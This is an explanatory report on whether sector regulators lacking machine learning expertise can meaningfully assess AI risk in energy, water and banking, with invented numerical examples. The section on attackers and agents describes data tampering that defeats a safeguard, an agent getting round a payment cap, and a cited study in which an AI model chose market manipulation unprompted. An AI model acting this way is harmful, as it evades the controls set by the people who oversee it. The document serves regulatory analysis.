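# Whether sector regulators without machine learning expertise can meaningfully assess AI risk

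## What sector regulators are asked to assess

A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one industry, such as banking, water or aviation. Most are older than modern AI, and they mainly employ engineers, economists, lawyers, accountants and inspectors. The industries they oversee now use AI to forecast electricity demand, spot fraudulent payments, predict when a generator will break down and drive some vehicles. Governments have mostly asked existing regulators to assess the risks. In the United States, an executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, required an AI risk assessment for every sector of critical infrastructure. The United Kingdom has left AI largely to its existing regulators.

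Few sector regulators employ people with machine learning expertise, meaning the ability to build, test and find faults in systems that learn from data. People disagree about how much that matters. For example, someone may know a power grid thoroughly but know a forecasting model only from its supplier's description. It is unclear how well that person can judge the risk of using the model to help run the grid.

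### Regulators and coordinators

Some sector regulators make binding rules, inspect firms and punish violations. Others only coordinate, by advising companies, passing on warnings and bringing companies together. In the United States, sector risk management agencies have the coordinating role in security. Each of these federal agencies leads on protecting one or more infrastructure sectors. *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office (GAO), lists nine of them for 16 sectors. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) is the national coordinator above them. The Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026) explains that private companies own much of the infrastructure and that the partnerships CISA leads are voluntary.

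| Sector | US coordinator | Main US rule-makers | Main UK rule-makers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | Department of Energy | Federal Energy Regulatory Commission; state utility commissions | Ofgem |
| Water | Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) | EPA; state drinking-water agencies | Drinking Water Inspectorate (England and Wales) |
| Finance | Treasury | Federal Reserve; Office of the Comptroller of the Currency; Securities and Exchange Commission | Prudential Regulation Authority; Financial Conduct Authority |
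| Transport | Departments of Transportation and Homeland Security | Federal Aviation Administration; National Highway Traffic Safety Administration | Civil Aviation Authority; Office of Rail and Road |

In the European Union, the European Central Bank supervises the largest euro-area banks and the Union's aviation safety agency certifies aircraft, while energy and water regulation remains mostly national.

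One agency can hold both roles, as the EPA does. It sets and enforces standards for drinking water, and the law also requires larger water systems to assess their vulnerabilities and write emergency plans. The EPA took at least 100 enforcement actions over that requirement between 2020 and 2024, according to the Congressional Research Service (2026), and reported in 2024 that more than 70% of the systems it had inspected since the previous September were in violation.

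The EPA has little power over cybersecurity more broadly. In October 2023 it withdrew a memorandum that had added cybersecurity to routine surveys of water systems, amid a dispute over its statutory authority (Congressional Research Service, *July 2026 Water System Cyber Incidents*, 2026). In *Critical Infrastructure Protection*, testimony to a House subcommittee on behalf of GAO, Hinchman (2026) reported that the EPA had since found critical gaps. Wastewater plants and certain drinking-water systems have no duty to assess their cyber risk, and existing law gives the agency little means of imposing one. The sector has more than 153,000 drinking-water systems and 16,500 wastewater systems. So although the EPA regulates lead in the water, it can do little more than advise many utilities on the software that runs their pumps.

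The arrangements for coordination are also unsettled. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the mechanisms agencies and companies had used to confer since 2006, and the administration began moving responsibility to the states. A review of the policy that assigns sectors to agencies was due within 180 days. Hinchman noted that the government had published no changes as of May 2026.

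### The parts of a risk assessment

An AI risk assessment identifies how AI could cause harm in a sector, how likely and how bad that harm is, and what would reduce it. GAO takes its vocabulary from federal guidance on computer systems:

- A threat is a circumstance or event that could do harm.
- A vulnerability is a weakness that a threat could exploit.
- Likelihood is the probability that the threat can exploit the weakness.
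- Impact is the size of the resulting harm.
- The level of risk combines likelihood and impact.

An agency that knows only the likelihood or only the severity of each danger can list the dangers but has no sound way to rank them. The simplest way to combine the two measures is to multiply them, so a fault that occurs every year and costs $1 million ranks equally with one that occurs once in 50 years and costs $50 million. Many assessments use grades such as "low" and "high" instead of numbers, which is workable as long as the grades reflect both likelihood and severity.

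These terms come from computer security, and GAO's definition of impact still refers to the unauthorized disclosure, alteration or destruction of information, and to the loss of information or systems. That definition fits a hacker tampering with a model better than it fits a model that nobody has attacked but that is wrong under unusual conditions. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), joint guidance with agencies from Australia, the United Kingdom and other allies, defines AI risk more broadly, as the probability that adding AI to a system will cause an event that harms the safety, security or function of infrastructure. (Operational technology is the equipment that monitors and controls physical processes, such as the controllers of pumps and valves.)

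US guidance also sorts AI risks by their source. CISA gave the sector agencies three categories in December 2023, which GAO sets out:

- **Attacks using AI.** A criminal might use a language model to write messages that trick a plant's employees into revealing how its security works. The plant itself need not use any AI.
- **Attacks on AI systems.** An intruder manipulates a model that supports infrastructure so that it acts harmfully, for instance by corrupting the data it relies on.
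- **Failures in design and implementation.** No attacker is involved. The AI malfunctions because of the way people planned it, built it or put it to use.

Attacks that use AI are largely a matter for cybersecurity specialists, whom many regulators already employ or can call on. A lack of machine learning expertise is likely to hamper regulators most when they assess design failures, because the harm then comes from the model and the way people use it.

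### How a learned model differs from ordinary software

An engineer might program a water pump's controller to start the pump if the water in the tank falls below two metres. An inspector can read this rule and test it by lowering the water to 1.9 metres, and the pump will start every time.

Developers build a machine learning model by supplying a large number of past cases, and a training program adjusts the model's internal numbers, of which there may be billions, until its outputs fit those cases. No line of code states the rule behind a given output. Conventional statistics also works from data, but the analyst chooses a formula and assumes that the data follow a certain pattern. CISA and its partner agencies explain that machine learning can handle more complex relationships, but that people may struggle to trace why a model gave a particular answer. Large language models, the systems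 behind chatbots, can also give different answers to the same question, because their engineers usually build in some randomness.

AI models fit poorly with the way infrastructure is usually regulated. In *Securing Critical Infrastructure in the Age of AI*, Crichton, Ji and colleagues (2024) report on a workshop of federal officials, researchers and people from five infrastructure sectors. They describe a "compliance culture" in which a company either meets a requirement or does not. A model's outputs are probabilistic, so there is no clear way to pass or fail it on a rule that it must never do a certain thing. It is also impossible to test every input that a complex model might receive.

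Two terms from machine learning matter especially for regulators. The first is distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the conditions in which it is used. For example, a factory may change its process, or a model trained on mild winters may be used in a harsh one. CISA lists a common form of this as "model drift", in which accuracy declines as new data diverge from the training data. An ordinary program will often stop or report an error when it receives an input it cannot handle, but a learned model may keep producing numbers that look much like its usual ones.

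The second term is evaluation, a structured test of what an AI system can do or how it fails. The agencies advise operators to test a model first on dedicated test equipment, then on realistic systems that control nothing live, and only then in production. They also want operators to know in which states the model fails and how many false alarms it raises for each real fault. A detector that is 99% accurate can still raise far more false alarms than there are real faults. If it raises a false alarm on 1% of normal readings and the fault is present in one reading out of 10,000, it will produce about 100 false alarms for every real fault.

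Developers commonly evaluate a model on historical data that they held back from training. This is a fair test of how the model performs in conditions like those in its training data, but it gives little information about distribution shift, because the held-back data come from the same years and the same weather.

### An invented example: forecasting electricity demand

Suppose that a grid operator uses AI to forecast the next day's electricity demand, a use that Crichton and colleagues give as typical of the energy sector. All the figures here are fictional. On 4 days a year the weather lies outside anything in the model's training data. On 5% of those days the forecast is badly wrong. Staff in the control room catch most bad forecasts but miss 10% of them, and a bad forecast that they miss leaves too little generation ready, so that some customers lose power. The expected number of failures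 is

4 × 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.02 a year, or one in 50 years.

Now suppose that the true error rate on the strange days is 50%, with everything else unchanged:

4 × 0.50 × 0.10 = 0.2 a year, or one in five years.

An energy regulator can supply every figure in this calculation except the 5%. It can get the 4 days by comparing weather records with the dates of the training data, and the 10% from control-room logs and drills. It would have to keep checking the 10%, because CISA and its partners warn that people who rely too heavily on AI can overlook problems the AI fails to detect. The regulator also knows what a power cut costs, probably better than the model's developer does. But it can't get the 5% from long experience of power grids, because that figure describes how a particular model behaves in weather absent from its training data.

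The model's overall accuracy will not show it either. If the forecasts are sound on all ordinary days, the better model avoids a bad error on about 99.95% of days and the worse one on about 99.45%, and both figures would look excellent.

A regulator could find out without much machine learning expertise by asking the operator to run the model for a year without acting on its forecasts. A model that errs badly on half of the strange days has only about a 6% chance of getting through four of them without a bad error, so the trial would probably expose it. Telling a 5% error rate from a 10% one is much harder and could take decades at four days a year. The count also starts again whenever the developer retrains the model, which is a problem because the joint guidance recommends regular updates. A quicker method is to retrain the model without the hottest and coldest days on record and see how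 well it forecasts them. But somebody has to think of that test, obtain the model and its data, run the test competently and know how far to trust the result.

### Three kinds of knowledge

The example involves three kinds of knowledge, which arguments about "AI expertise" often treat as one. Sector knowledge covers how the grid responds to a shortfall, which customers suffer first and what reserves cost. Knowledge of cybersecurity and model checking covers whether an intruder could alter the weather data, whether the company tested the version it actually uses, and whether the people who checked the model were independent of those who built it. Model checking is an established discipline in banking, where it is called model risk management. Machine learning expertise allows someone to suspect that the 5% figure is wrong and to design a test that would show it.

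Cyber risk and AI risk overlap in practice. Crichton and colleagues describe the skills for managing them as "similar but not identical". Access controls and data protection carry over, but designing AI systems requires expertise that many infrastructure companies lack. Participants in their workshop also saw a shortage of people who understand both AI and infrastructure, among AI suppliers as well as operators. In joint guidance, CISA and its partners advise operators to involve specialists in operational technology, information technology and AI, together with their cybersecurity teams. A regulator that wants to check the operators' work needs much the same expertise.

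Sector knowledge is not guaranteed either. In September 2026 CISA was looking for general infrastructure security experts rather than sector specialists (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). Its acting chief wanted staff who could switch subjects at short notice. A coordinator that staffs itself this way will probably rely more on the sector agencies for detailed knowledge of each industry.

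### When an assessment is meaningful

GAO judged the US sector assessments by six activities: documenting the method, identifying uses of AI, identifying potential risks, evaluating the level of risk, identifying ways to reduce it, and matching those remedies to the risks. This is a reasonable test of completeness. An agency could pass it, however, by copying the 5% from the supplier's brochure. A stricter test, and the working definition of "meaningful" from here on, has four parts:

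1. The assessment names specific systems and specific failures. "AI may give unreliable results" is too vague; "the day-ahead demand model may err on days hotter than any in its training data" is specific enough.
2. It ranks those failures, using both likelihood and impact.
3. It could expose a firm's false claim. If the company reports 5% and the truth is 50%, some step in the process would be likely to bring the difference to light.
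4. It could change a decision, such as whether to approve the model, how much reserve power to require or which company to inspect next.

Machine learning expertise matters most for the third part and, to a lesser degree, for the ranking, because the ranking depends on estimates of likelihood. But an assessment can fail the test for other reasons. A regulator with excellent specialists but no legal right to see the model may be unable to check the company's figure. A coordinator may produce a specific, well-ranked assessment that no company is required to act on, which is roughly the EPA's position with wastewater plants. An agency with only a few weeks to cover a whole industry will struggle to test anything. A poor assessment alone is therefore weak evidence that the agency needed machine learning staff.

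## The view that sector knowledge and existing rules are enough

Many regulators, and some scholars of regulation, think a sector regulator can oversee AI with the powers and knowledge it already has. They accept that a model can fail in ways a bank examiner or a grid engineer would not foresee, but they think the regulator seldom has to foresee the failure. It can instead limit the damage a bad output does and make the company prove that the model is under control.

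### Rules that ignore the technology

The Bank of England takes this position, and its deputy governor for financial stability, Sarah Breeden, defended it in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026), addressed to a parliamentary committee that had accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach. She described the Bank's 2023 principles for banks' models as "technology-agnostic and outcomes-focussed". Such rules set the outcome a firm must achieve, whatever technology it uses. For example, a bank must estimate its losses on bad loans soundly whether a clerk, a formula or a neural network produces the estimate. On this view, a supervisor who can judge loan losses needs no separate rulebook for neural networks.

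Breeden pointed to a 2022 consultation in which many respondents saw no regulatory barriers to safe AI, and noted that the industry has welcomed the approach since. This is fair evidence that the rules do not obstruct AI, but much weaker evidence that supervisors would notice an unsafe model. Banks also have an obvious interest in keeping the rules as they are.

US officials gave a similar account to GAO for its May 2025 audit of AI in finance. Most of the financial regulators it interviewed thought their existing legal powers were generally sufficient for now. Lending law, for example, applies whether or not a lender uses a model to make decisions. The credit union regulator disagreed because it cannot examine its firms' technology suppliers. But the officials were talking about legal authority, which an agency can have without staff who know how to use it. Later that year a banking trade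 group, CBA (2025), asked the government to close "AI knowledge gaps" among the banking agencies' staff, complaining that examiners who do not understand AI worry about it too much.

The scholarly case for this view rests on how varied AI is. Cary Coglianese, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, set it out in The Regulatory Review's *How to Regulate Artificial Intelligence* in January 2024. A regulator will almost never know enough to tell companies exactly how to design and train their models. It could instead set a performance standard and test for it, which works if the outcome is easy to measure. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, give the example of AI-assisted brakes, which can take the same test as any other brakes. For many other uses, nobody can define or monitor the right outcome well enough to set such a standard.

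Coglianese therefore favors management-based regulation, which requires a company to identify its own risks, plan how to control them, keep records and let others inspect the results. The regulator does not need to know as much about each model as the company does. The European Union's AI Act uses this approach for high-risk systems, and *Regulatory Markets* (2023) classifies almost all Western AI regulation so far as management-based.

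### Limiting the consequences

A bad demand forecast does harm through the decisions based on it, such as when the grid operator has too little generation ready. Grid engineers understand that part of the system well, and the regulator can put its safeguards there. It can require a backup, a person who must approve the decision, or a hard limit that the model cannot override.

Take the invented grid operator again. Suppose that on any day with a forecast of extreme heat or cold, the regulator makes the operator keep a fixed minimum of generation ready, whatever demand the model predicts. Engineers set the minimum from past peaks, and it is generous enough that only 0.1% of bad demand forecasts still leave the grid short. The minimum takes the place of the control-room staff, who missed 10%. Even with the worse model, which errs badly on half of the four strange days, the expected number of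 failures is

4 × 0.50 × 0.001 = 0.002 a year, or one in 500 years.

Even if the model were wrong on every strange day, the figure would still be only one in 250 years, so the regulator no longer needs to know the model's error rate. But generation sits idle on days when the forecast was right, which reduces the savings from using the model. An energy regulator is well placed to judge whether that cost is worth paying.

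The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, now takes a similar view. In a November 2026 framework for its examiners, OCC (2026) suggests ranking AI by the consequences of failure, the authority the bank gives it and the degree of human oversight, rather than by technical sophistication. A simple program that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents, and an examiner can make that comparison without knowing how either works.

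Human checks are probably the least dependable safeguard. In 2018 a self-driving test car in Arizona killed a woman crossing the road. Coglianese and Crum recount that the system detected her 5.6 seconds before the crash but did not recognize her as a person, and that the backup driver, who was supposed to take over, was allegedly watching television on a phone. Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, an international body of financial authorities, consider overall accountability more important than having a person check each output.

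Hard limits have a weakness of their own. The 0.1% figure assumes that whatever spoils the demand forecast leaves the limit intact. In the example, the minimum applies only when the weather forecast is extreme. If the weather feed wrongly reports a mild day, the model underestimates demand and the minimum never comes into force. Suppose that 2% of bad demand forecasts arise this way:

4 × 0.50 × (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.001) ≈ 0.042 a year, or about one in 24 years.

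A small shared fault makes failures about 20 times as frequent as in the first calculation. Finding the fault requires an engineer who knows how the control room gets its data. That is mostly sector knowledge, so the regulator may still manage without a machine learning specialist.

Limits also can't catch some harms. If a credit model wrongly turns down applicants from one ethnic group, each refusal looks ordinary, and the harm shows only in the pattern across many decisions. The regulator then has to examine the model's decisions or make the bank do it.

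### Making the company prove its case

Coglianese and Crum cite research on management-based regulation in other fields, which found lower toxic air pollution in US states that required companies to plan how to prevent it, and fewer foodborne illnesses after food producers had to write safety plans. These results are encouraging, but in both cases researchers could count the harm without relying on the companies' paperwork. They would have no such count for a model that fails badly once in several years. Coglianese also warns that the evidence on long-term effects is less clear, and that impact assessments can turn into "rote paperwork exercises".

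Banking has a detailed version of this approach, called model risk management. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency and the Federal Reserve issued joint guidance on it in 2011, and the third main banking agency, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, adopted that guidance in 2017. On April 17, 2026, the three agencies replaced it with new guidance. The Federal Reserve's version is titled *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026). The new guidance follows the same sequence as the old.

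1. **Inventory.** The bank lists the models it uses or is developing, with enough detail to understand the risk of each and of all of them together. Several models that share the same data may fail at the same time.
2. **Ranking.** The bank asks how much business depends on the model's output and what the output is for. A model that sets the price of a large loan portfolio ranks high. If a model is immaterial, the bank may do little more than record it and watch for changes. Complexity, doubtful assumptions and poor data add to the risk.
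3. **Validation.** Before first use, in most cases, people with expertise, independence and enough standing to force changes review the model. They examine its design and data, and compare its outputs with what actually happened.
4. **Monitoring.** The bank keeps comparing outputs with results as customers and markets change. If errors pass a threshold that it has set, it adjusts, recalibrates or rebuilds the model.

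The examiner reads the records that this produces. A grid operator could keep the same records for its demand model, and an energy regulator could question them:

| Step | What the operator's records contain | What an examiner could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | The model's supplier, version and years of training data | Which other systems use the same weather feed? |
| Ranking | "High", because a bad forecast can cut off customers | Who can lower the ranking, and has anyone done so? |
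| Validation | A report by someone who did not build the model | Did the tests include days hotter than any in the training data? |
| Monitoring | Forecast errors, month by month and by temperature | What size of error makes you stop using the model? |

None of these questions requires the examiner to know how to train a model, and the question about hot days might well expose a false 5% error rate. Examiners do not have to invent the questions either. In September 2026, the umbrella group of US state regulators, whose members supervise about 79% of the country's banks, published a set of questions, documents and risk tiers for inspecting AI, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026).

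### What the current rules require

The 2026 guidance is looser than this sequence implies. The agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and they promise not to criticize a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act against violations of law, or against unsafe practices that result from poor control of models. The OCC bulletin announcing the change, *Model Risk Management* (2026), also withdrew the handbook booklet on model risk and the 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring.

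The agencies left out generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks by itself, because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". Ordinary machine learning models, such as one that predicts loan defaults, remain in scope. The OCC said that the agencies would soon ask for information on banks' use of AI, and its November framework covers some of what was left out. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework places no new expectations on banks. (The OCC now uses the term "super intelligence" for AI, following an executive order.) The framework only sets out what examiners may consider, so an examiner who finds that a bank has ignored all of it would have to rely on some other rule.

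In the United Kingdom, the 2023 principles remain in place. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, wrote them to cover any kind of model but included factors that matter for AI. In October 2025 it met chief risk officers from some of the largest firms to discuss how the principles apply to machine learning, including ranking, independent validation, explainability and overfitting, which is when a model fits its past data too closely to predict new cases well. In her letter, Breeden promised further work on the principles in 2026 and made AI a topic in supervisors' regular meetings with firms. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the other main financial regulator, published *AI in financial services* (2026) in October, a collection of good and poor practice drawn partly from its supervision.

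### Who notices a poor validation?

Suppose the grid operator's validation report describes a test on 12 days hotter or colder than anything in the training data, with no bad forecast on any of them. A careful examiner who knows some statistics can check how strong this evidence is. A model that errs on half of such days would almost never pass, but one that errs on 20% of them has about a 7% chance of passing (0.8 multiplied by itself 12 times). The evidence therefore looks strong, though not conclusive.

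Suppose the developers had tried 40 versions of the model and kept one that did well on those same 12 days. If every version really errs 20% of the time, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one gets all 12 days right is about 94%. Related versions tend to make the same mistakes, so the true chance would be lower, but the clean result is still much weaker evidence than it seemed, even if every line of the report is accurate. People who build models know to ask how many versions the team tried and whether it had already used the test days to choose among them, but an examiner trained in accounting or power engineering might not.

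Ranking can go wrong earlier in the process. The OCC reviewed AI at seven large banks between 2019 and 2023. GAO reports that many had satisfactory practices, but some had classified their machine learning models as low risk, which can mean less frequent evaluation and looser controls. The OCC noticed this, which supports the view that sector knowledge and existing rules are enough. But the OCC does have modeling skills, and its contact for questions about the 2026 guidance is its chief economist. Banking supervision shows what regulators can do when they have staff used to statistical models, which water or rail inspectors may not have.

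In reply, Coglianese and Crum suggest that regulators could require outside audits, and that a reviewer of the Arizona company's plans might have called for more testing at night. Regulators can also compare firms, and ask a bank why it ranks a model "low" when its rivals rank similar models "high". Once one specialist has thought to ask about the 40 versions, regulators can add the question to the standard list for every examiner to use. Coglianese nevertheless says that regulators must build the capacity to judge the quality of companies' risk management. This is a substantial concession, because when a company's risk management consists largely of testing models, regulators have to be able to judge the tests.

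Noticing a poor validation also helps little unless the regulator acts on it. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports that the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee wants regulators to scrap policies that make it harder for examiners to criticize banks. In *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI*, Patrick Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues that examiners can use some of their existing tools to make sure AI systems operate safely, even though the federal guidance stopped short of setting rules. The two positions are compatible, because supervisors with a good method of inspection must still be free to act on what they find.

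### When the model belongs to a vendor

Many companies buy their models, and a supplier may refuse to disclose the code, training data or method. The US agencies acknowledge this but say the principles still apply. They advise a bank to understand the product's design, development data and performance, and to keep checking its outputs against real results.

The second piece of advice is practical because a bank can run a closed fraud detector on last year's payments and count how many known frauds it catches, without seeing inside the model. This works well for common events but badly for rare ones. With a closed model, the grid operator cannot use the quicker test of retraining without the extreme days, so it has to wait for unusual weather. To understand the development data, the bank depends on what the supplier chooses to tell it.

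The best reply from people who hold this view is that a company can still limit the consequences of using a model it cannot examine. It can restrict what it uses the model for, keep an alternative ready, and refuse to buy for critical uses unless the supplier allows testing. A large bank has the bargaining power to insist on testing, but a small water utility probably does not.

In the United Kingdom, the Treasury can also designate a supplier as a "critical third party", which brings its services to financial firms under the regulators' direct oversight. The rules date from November 2024, but Breeden wrote in April 2026 that the Treasury had not yet designated any suppliers. Direct oversight would solve the problem of access, but the regulator would still need someone able to examine what the supplier handed over.

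### Attackers and agents

The 0.1% in the grid example covers only accidental errors, not ones an attacker chooses. An attacker who knows about the minimum and can alter the weather data will report a mild day during a cold spell, which both misleads the model and keeps the minimum from taking effect. If the attacker succeeds once a year, the grid fails once a year, 500 times as often as the first calculation implied.

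Engineers can respond by making the limit independent of anything the attacker could reach. The operator could trigger the minimum from its own thermometers, on separate equipment, or keep it in force all winter at greater cost. Cybersecurity specialists and grid engineers can check such an arrangement together. Hard limits can therefore remain effective against attacks without machine learning expertise, provided somebody has checked that they are independent.

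AI agents are harder to contain, because an agent can take many actions through several systems, and a limit on each action does little to limit what they can achieve together. Suppose a bank lets an agent make payments of up to $10,000 without approval. The cap does not stop 500 payments of $9,900, which come to $4.95 million. The bank can add a daily total, but if the agent can also change customers' contact details or open accounts, each permission gives it new ways to cause the same loss. Market manipulation can also consist of orders that each pass every limit on size and price. GAO mentions a study in which an AI model identified manipulation as the best investment strategy, though nobody had programmed it to do so.

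Industry critics object that regulators have left this problem to the banks. The American Banker opinion article *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* makes that complaint about the April guidance. Another American Banker opinion article, *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, replies that the technology is changing too fast for any fixed framework. The agencies say that a bank's general risk management should determine the controls on tools outside the guidance.

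A more specific reply, in the OCC's framework, is to limit what the agent can reach. Morrison Foerster's summary lists the considerations: which systems and data an agent may use, whether its actions are reversible, and how the bank would suspend it and carry on without it. Examiners may also treat broad permissions as an opening for attackers. An agent that can read accounts but cannot move money will not empty them, however capable or badly trained it is. This is the argument from consequences again, and it is sound as long as the bank gives the agent few powers. It weakens as banks grant agents broader powers, which provide most of the commercial value.

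Limits at each firm also cannot control what happens when many firms' agents react to the same news by selling at once. The Bank of England is working with foreign counterparts to simulate how trading agents might herd, and with the UK AI Security Institute on the risks that the most advanced agents pose to financial stability. It also builds some of its own AI tools. Although the Bank's rules may be neutral about technology, its work on agents already draws on expertise well beyond banking.

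## The view that a regulator needs machine learning staff of its own

People who hold this view accept that hard limits and good records reduce the harm a bad model can do, but they doubt that a regulator can rely on a company's risk management unless someone on its staff can check it. A regulator whose staff can't judge a test also can't judge the claim that rests on it or work out what further evidence to ask for. Over time the regulator comes to depend on the companies it oversees to explain their own systems.

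Scholars of different subjects have reached this view. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) examines how well the European Union's AI Act copes with AI agents, and concludes that enforcement ultimately depends on the capacity of the authorities responsible for it. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (Ahern, 2025) studies sandboxes, in which a company tries out a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision. Ahern warns that a sandbox may lose companies' trust if its staff cannot understand the technical side of the systems being tested. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) covers the most advanced models. Caputo expects that companies will always do much of the leading evaluation work, and argues that governments need evaluation skills of their own to audit it.

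### The information gap

The company that built a model knows what data it used, how many versions it tried and which tests it ran but left out of its report. The regulator usually sees only the report. A drinking water inspector faces a similar gap but can test a water sample for lead without relying on what the utility discloses. Checking a model's accuracy figure is harder because somebody has to decide which data would be a fair test and then run the model on them.

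The AI Act leaves many important judgments to companies. As Gardhouse and colleagues explain, a provider normally decides for itself whether its system counts as high-risk and whether it meets the requirements, and no regulator has to approve the system before it goes on sale. The technical standards for high-risk systems describe how to measure accuracy, but not how accurate a system must be. Under the code of practice for general-purpose models, providers choose measures that are "appropriate" or "state of the art" and justify their choice. An official who receives such a justification has no threshold to compare it with, and can assess it only by knowing current good practice.

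Legal powers alone do not make up for a lack of machine learning expertise. The Act gives national authorities access to documentation, data sets and source code, according to the European Commission's *Market Surveillance Authorities under the AI Act*. (A market surveillance authority checks products that are on the market.) In the invented grid case, an energy regulator could use these powers to obtain the demand model's code and all its weather data, and learn little from either. The log of the 40 versions the developers tried would be more useful, but the regulator would have to know that developers keep such logs to ask for it.

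A regulator without machine learning staff can ask the company for help. Ahern notes that companies in a sandbox may feel they have to "educate" the regulator about their systems, and thinks the benefits of early contact may outweigh this. She is probably right about a first meeting. But if officials learn only from the company, they learn its idea of a good test and may not notice what that test leaves out. A standard list of questions helps only with weaknesses that somebody has already found, and a regulator without specialists will struggle to add to it.

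### What a competent review is worth

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much can depend on the quality of a test. Suppose that companies in a sector want to use 1,000 AI systems and that one in ten is unsafe. Each company tests its own system. Safe systems pass 95% of the time, but the tests are weak, so unsafe systems pass 60% of the time. Then 855 of the 900 safe systems pass, and so do 60 of the 100 unsafe ones. The chance that a system is unsafe, given that it has passed, is

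60 ÷ (60 + 855) ≈ 6.6%.

Before the test the chance was 10%, so the pass is worth something, but much less than most people would expect.

Now suppose that the regulator has a competent reviewer, who reads each test plan, rejects the weak ones and makes the company test again. Unsafe systems now pass only 15% of the time, and safe systems pass as often as before:

15 ÷ (15 + 855) ≈ 1.7%.

The reviewer has cut the risk that remains after a pass by almost three-quarters without building or running a model. A regulator without such a reviewer could not easily tell whether its tests were the weak ones or the better ones. About 92% of systems pass the weak tests and 87% pass the better ones, and either rate would look normal for a generally responsible industry.

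The second calculation assumes that the reviewer never fails a safe system. A stricter or less capable reviewer might demand tests that have little to do with how the system is really used, so that safe systems pass only 80% of the time.

| | Unsafe systems that pass (of 100) | Safe systems that pass (of 900) | Chance that a passed system is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company's test alone | 60 | 855 | 6.6% |
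| With a competent reviewer | 15 | 855 | 1.7% |
| With an overly strict reviewer | 15 | 720 | 2.0% |

The strict reviewer looks nearly as good in the last column but keeps 135 more safe systems out of use, some of which might have prevented accidents.

It is an open question how closely real reviewers resemble the competent one. Gardhouse and colleagues, Ahern and Caputo argue from law, institutional design and staffing figures, and do not measure how many unsafe systems a specialist catches. If companies' tests were already good enough that 20% of unsafe systems passed, the same reviewer would reduce the remaining risk only from about 2.3% to 1.7%. The case for specialists is therefore strongest where companies are inexperienced at testing or have reasons to test leniently.

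### The AI Act's staffing duty

The European Union has written this view into law. The European Commission's *Article 70*, as it stood in July 2026, requires each member state to give its AI authorities adequate technical, financial and human resources. The authorities must have enough staff "permanently available" who understand AI technologies and data in depth. These staff must also understand data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights and risks to health and safety, and know the relevant standards and laws. Each member state must review these resource and staffing needs every year.

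The provision sets no minimum number of specialists, so a government can argue that two are enough. It also leaves open whether each authority needs its own specialists or several can share them.

Governments have chosen very different authorities. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, keeps a country-by-country list:

- **Finland** has spread the work among existing regulators, including its Energy Authority and its Transport and Communications Agency.
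- **Ireland** has designated 15 existing bodies.
- **The Netherlands** proposed ten sector authorities in a draft of April 2026, among them the central bank and the financial markets regulator.
- **Cyprus** gave everything to its communications commissioner.
- **Italy** chose its national cybersecurity agency for market surveillance.

The Act gives oversight of AI in financial institutions to the bodies that already supervise them, as the law firm CMS points out in *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU*.

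Many governments were late even in naming an authority. *Who Oversees AI in the EU* (2025) found most states behind schedule a week before the deadline of August 2, 2025. By June 17, 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute, nine of the 27 states had designated both kinds of authority the Act requires, twelve had done so partly or had proposals pending, and six had designated none. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) counted only eight national contact points on the Commission's own list in March, three of which the Commission marked as awaiting final adoption. But that list seems out of date, since it omitted Finland and Denmark, whose designation laws were already in force.

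These counts show which bodies have the job but not whether anyone in them understands machine learning. Article 70 requires governments to report to the Commission every two years on their authorities' staff and money and whether these are adequate. The Commission passes the reports to a board of member states, but the article does not require anyone to publish them. One of the few public figures comes from Germany, where a draft law of September 2025 proposed the equivalent of 100 full-time staff for the national authority, as Gardhouse and colleagues report. Those staff would also run a sandbox and a help desk for companies, so fewer than 100 could review a test.

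### More time before the rules apply

In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the rules that the new staff would mostly enforce. The requirements for the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as credit scoring and the safety of electricity and water supply, now apply from December 2, 2027, instead of August 2, 2026. For AI in products that already have their own safety laws, the date is August 2, 2028. For aviation, corresponding requirements have to be added to aviation law.

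Lawmakers said one reason for the delay was that national authorities were set up late. This supports the view that detailed rules are of little use without people to apply them. It does not clearly prove it, because lawmakers also cited late technical standards, which companies would have needed however well the authorities were staffed.

The staffing duty did not change, so governments have 16 more months to hire and train people before the first high-risk requirements take effect, but less reason to hurry. The amending law also leaves sector authorities with some of the hardest cases. The AI Office, which oversees general-purpose models for the Commission, gains concentrated power over many systems built on those models, but there are exceptions, particularly where a sector already has its own supervisor.

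### Sandboxes as a test of capacity

The Act also requires every member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or with other states. Sandboxes can reveal gaps in expertise because the regulator has to work with a real system before it reaches the market. Ahern expects the authorities to face a very steep learning curve. They need people who understand the technology as well as the law, safety and fundamental rights, and who can apply that knowledge to complicated products. Sandboxes for financial technology have already taken a great deal of staff time.

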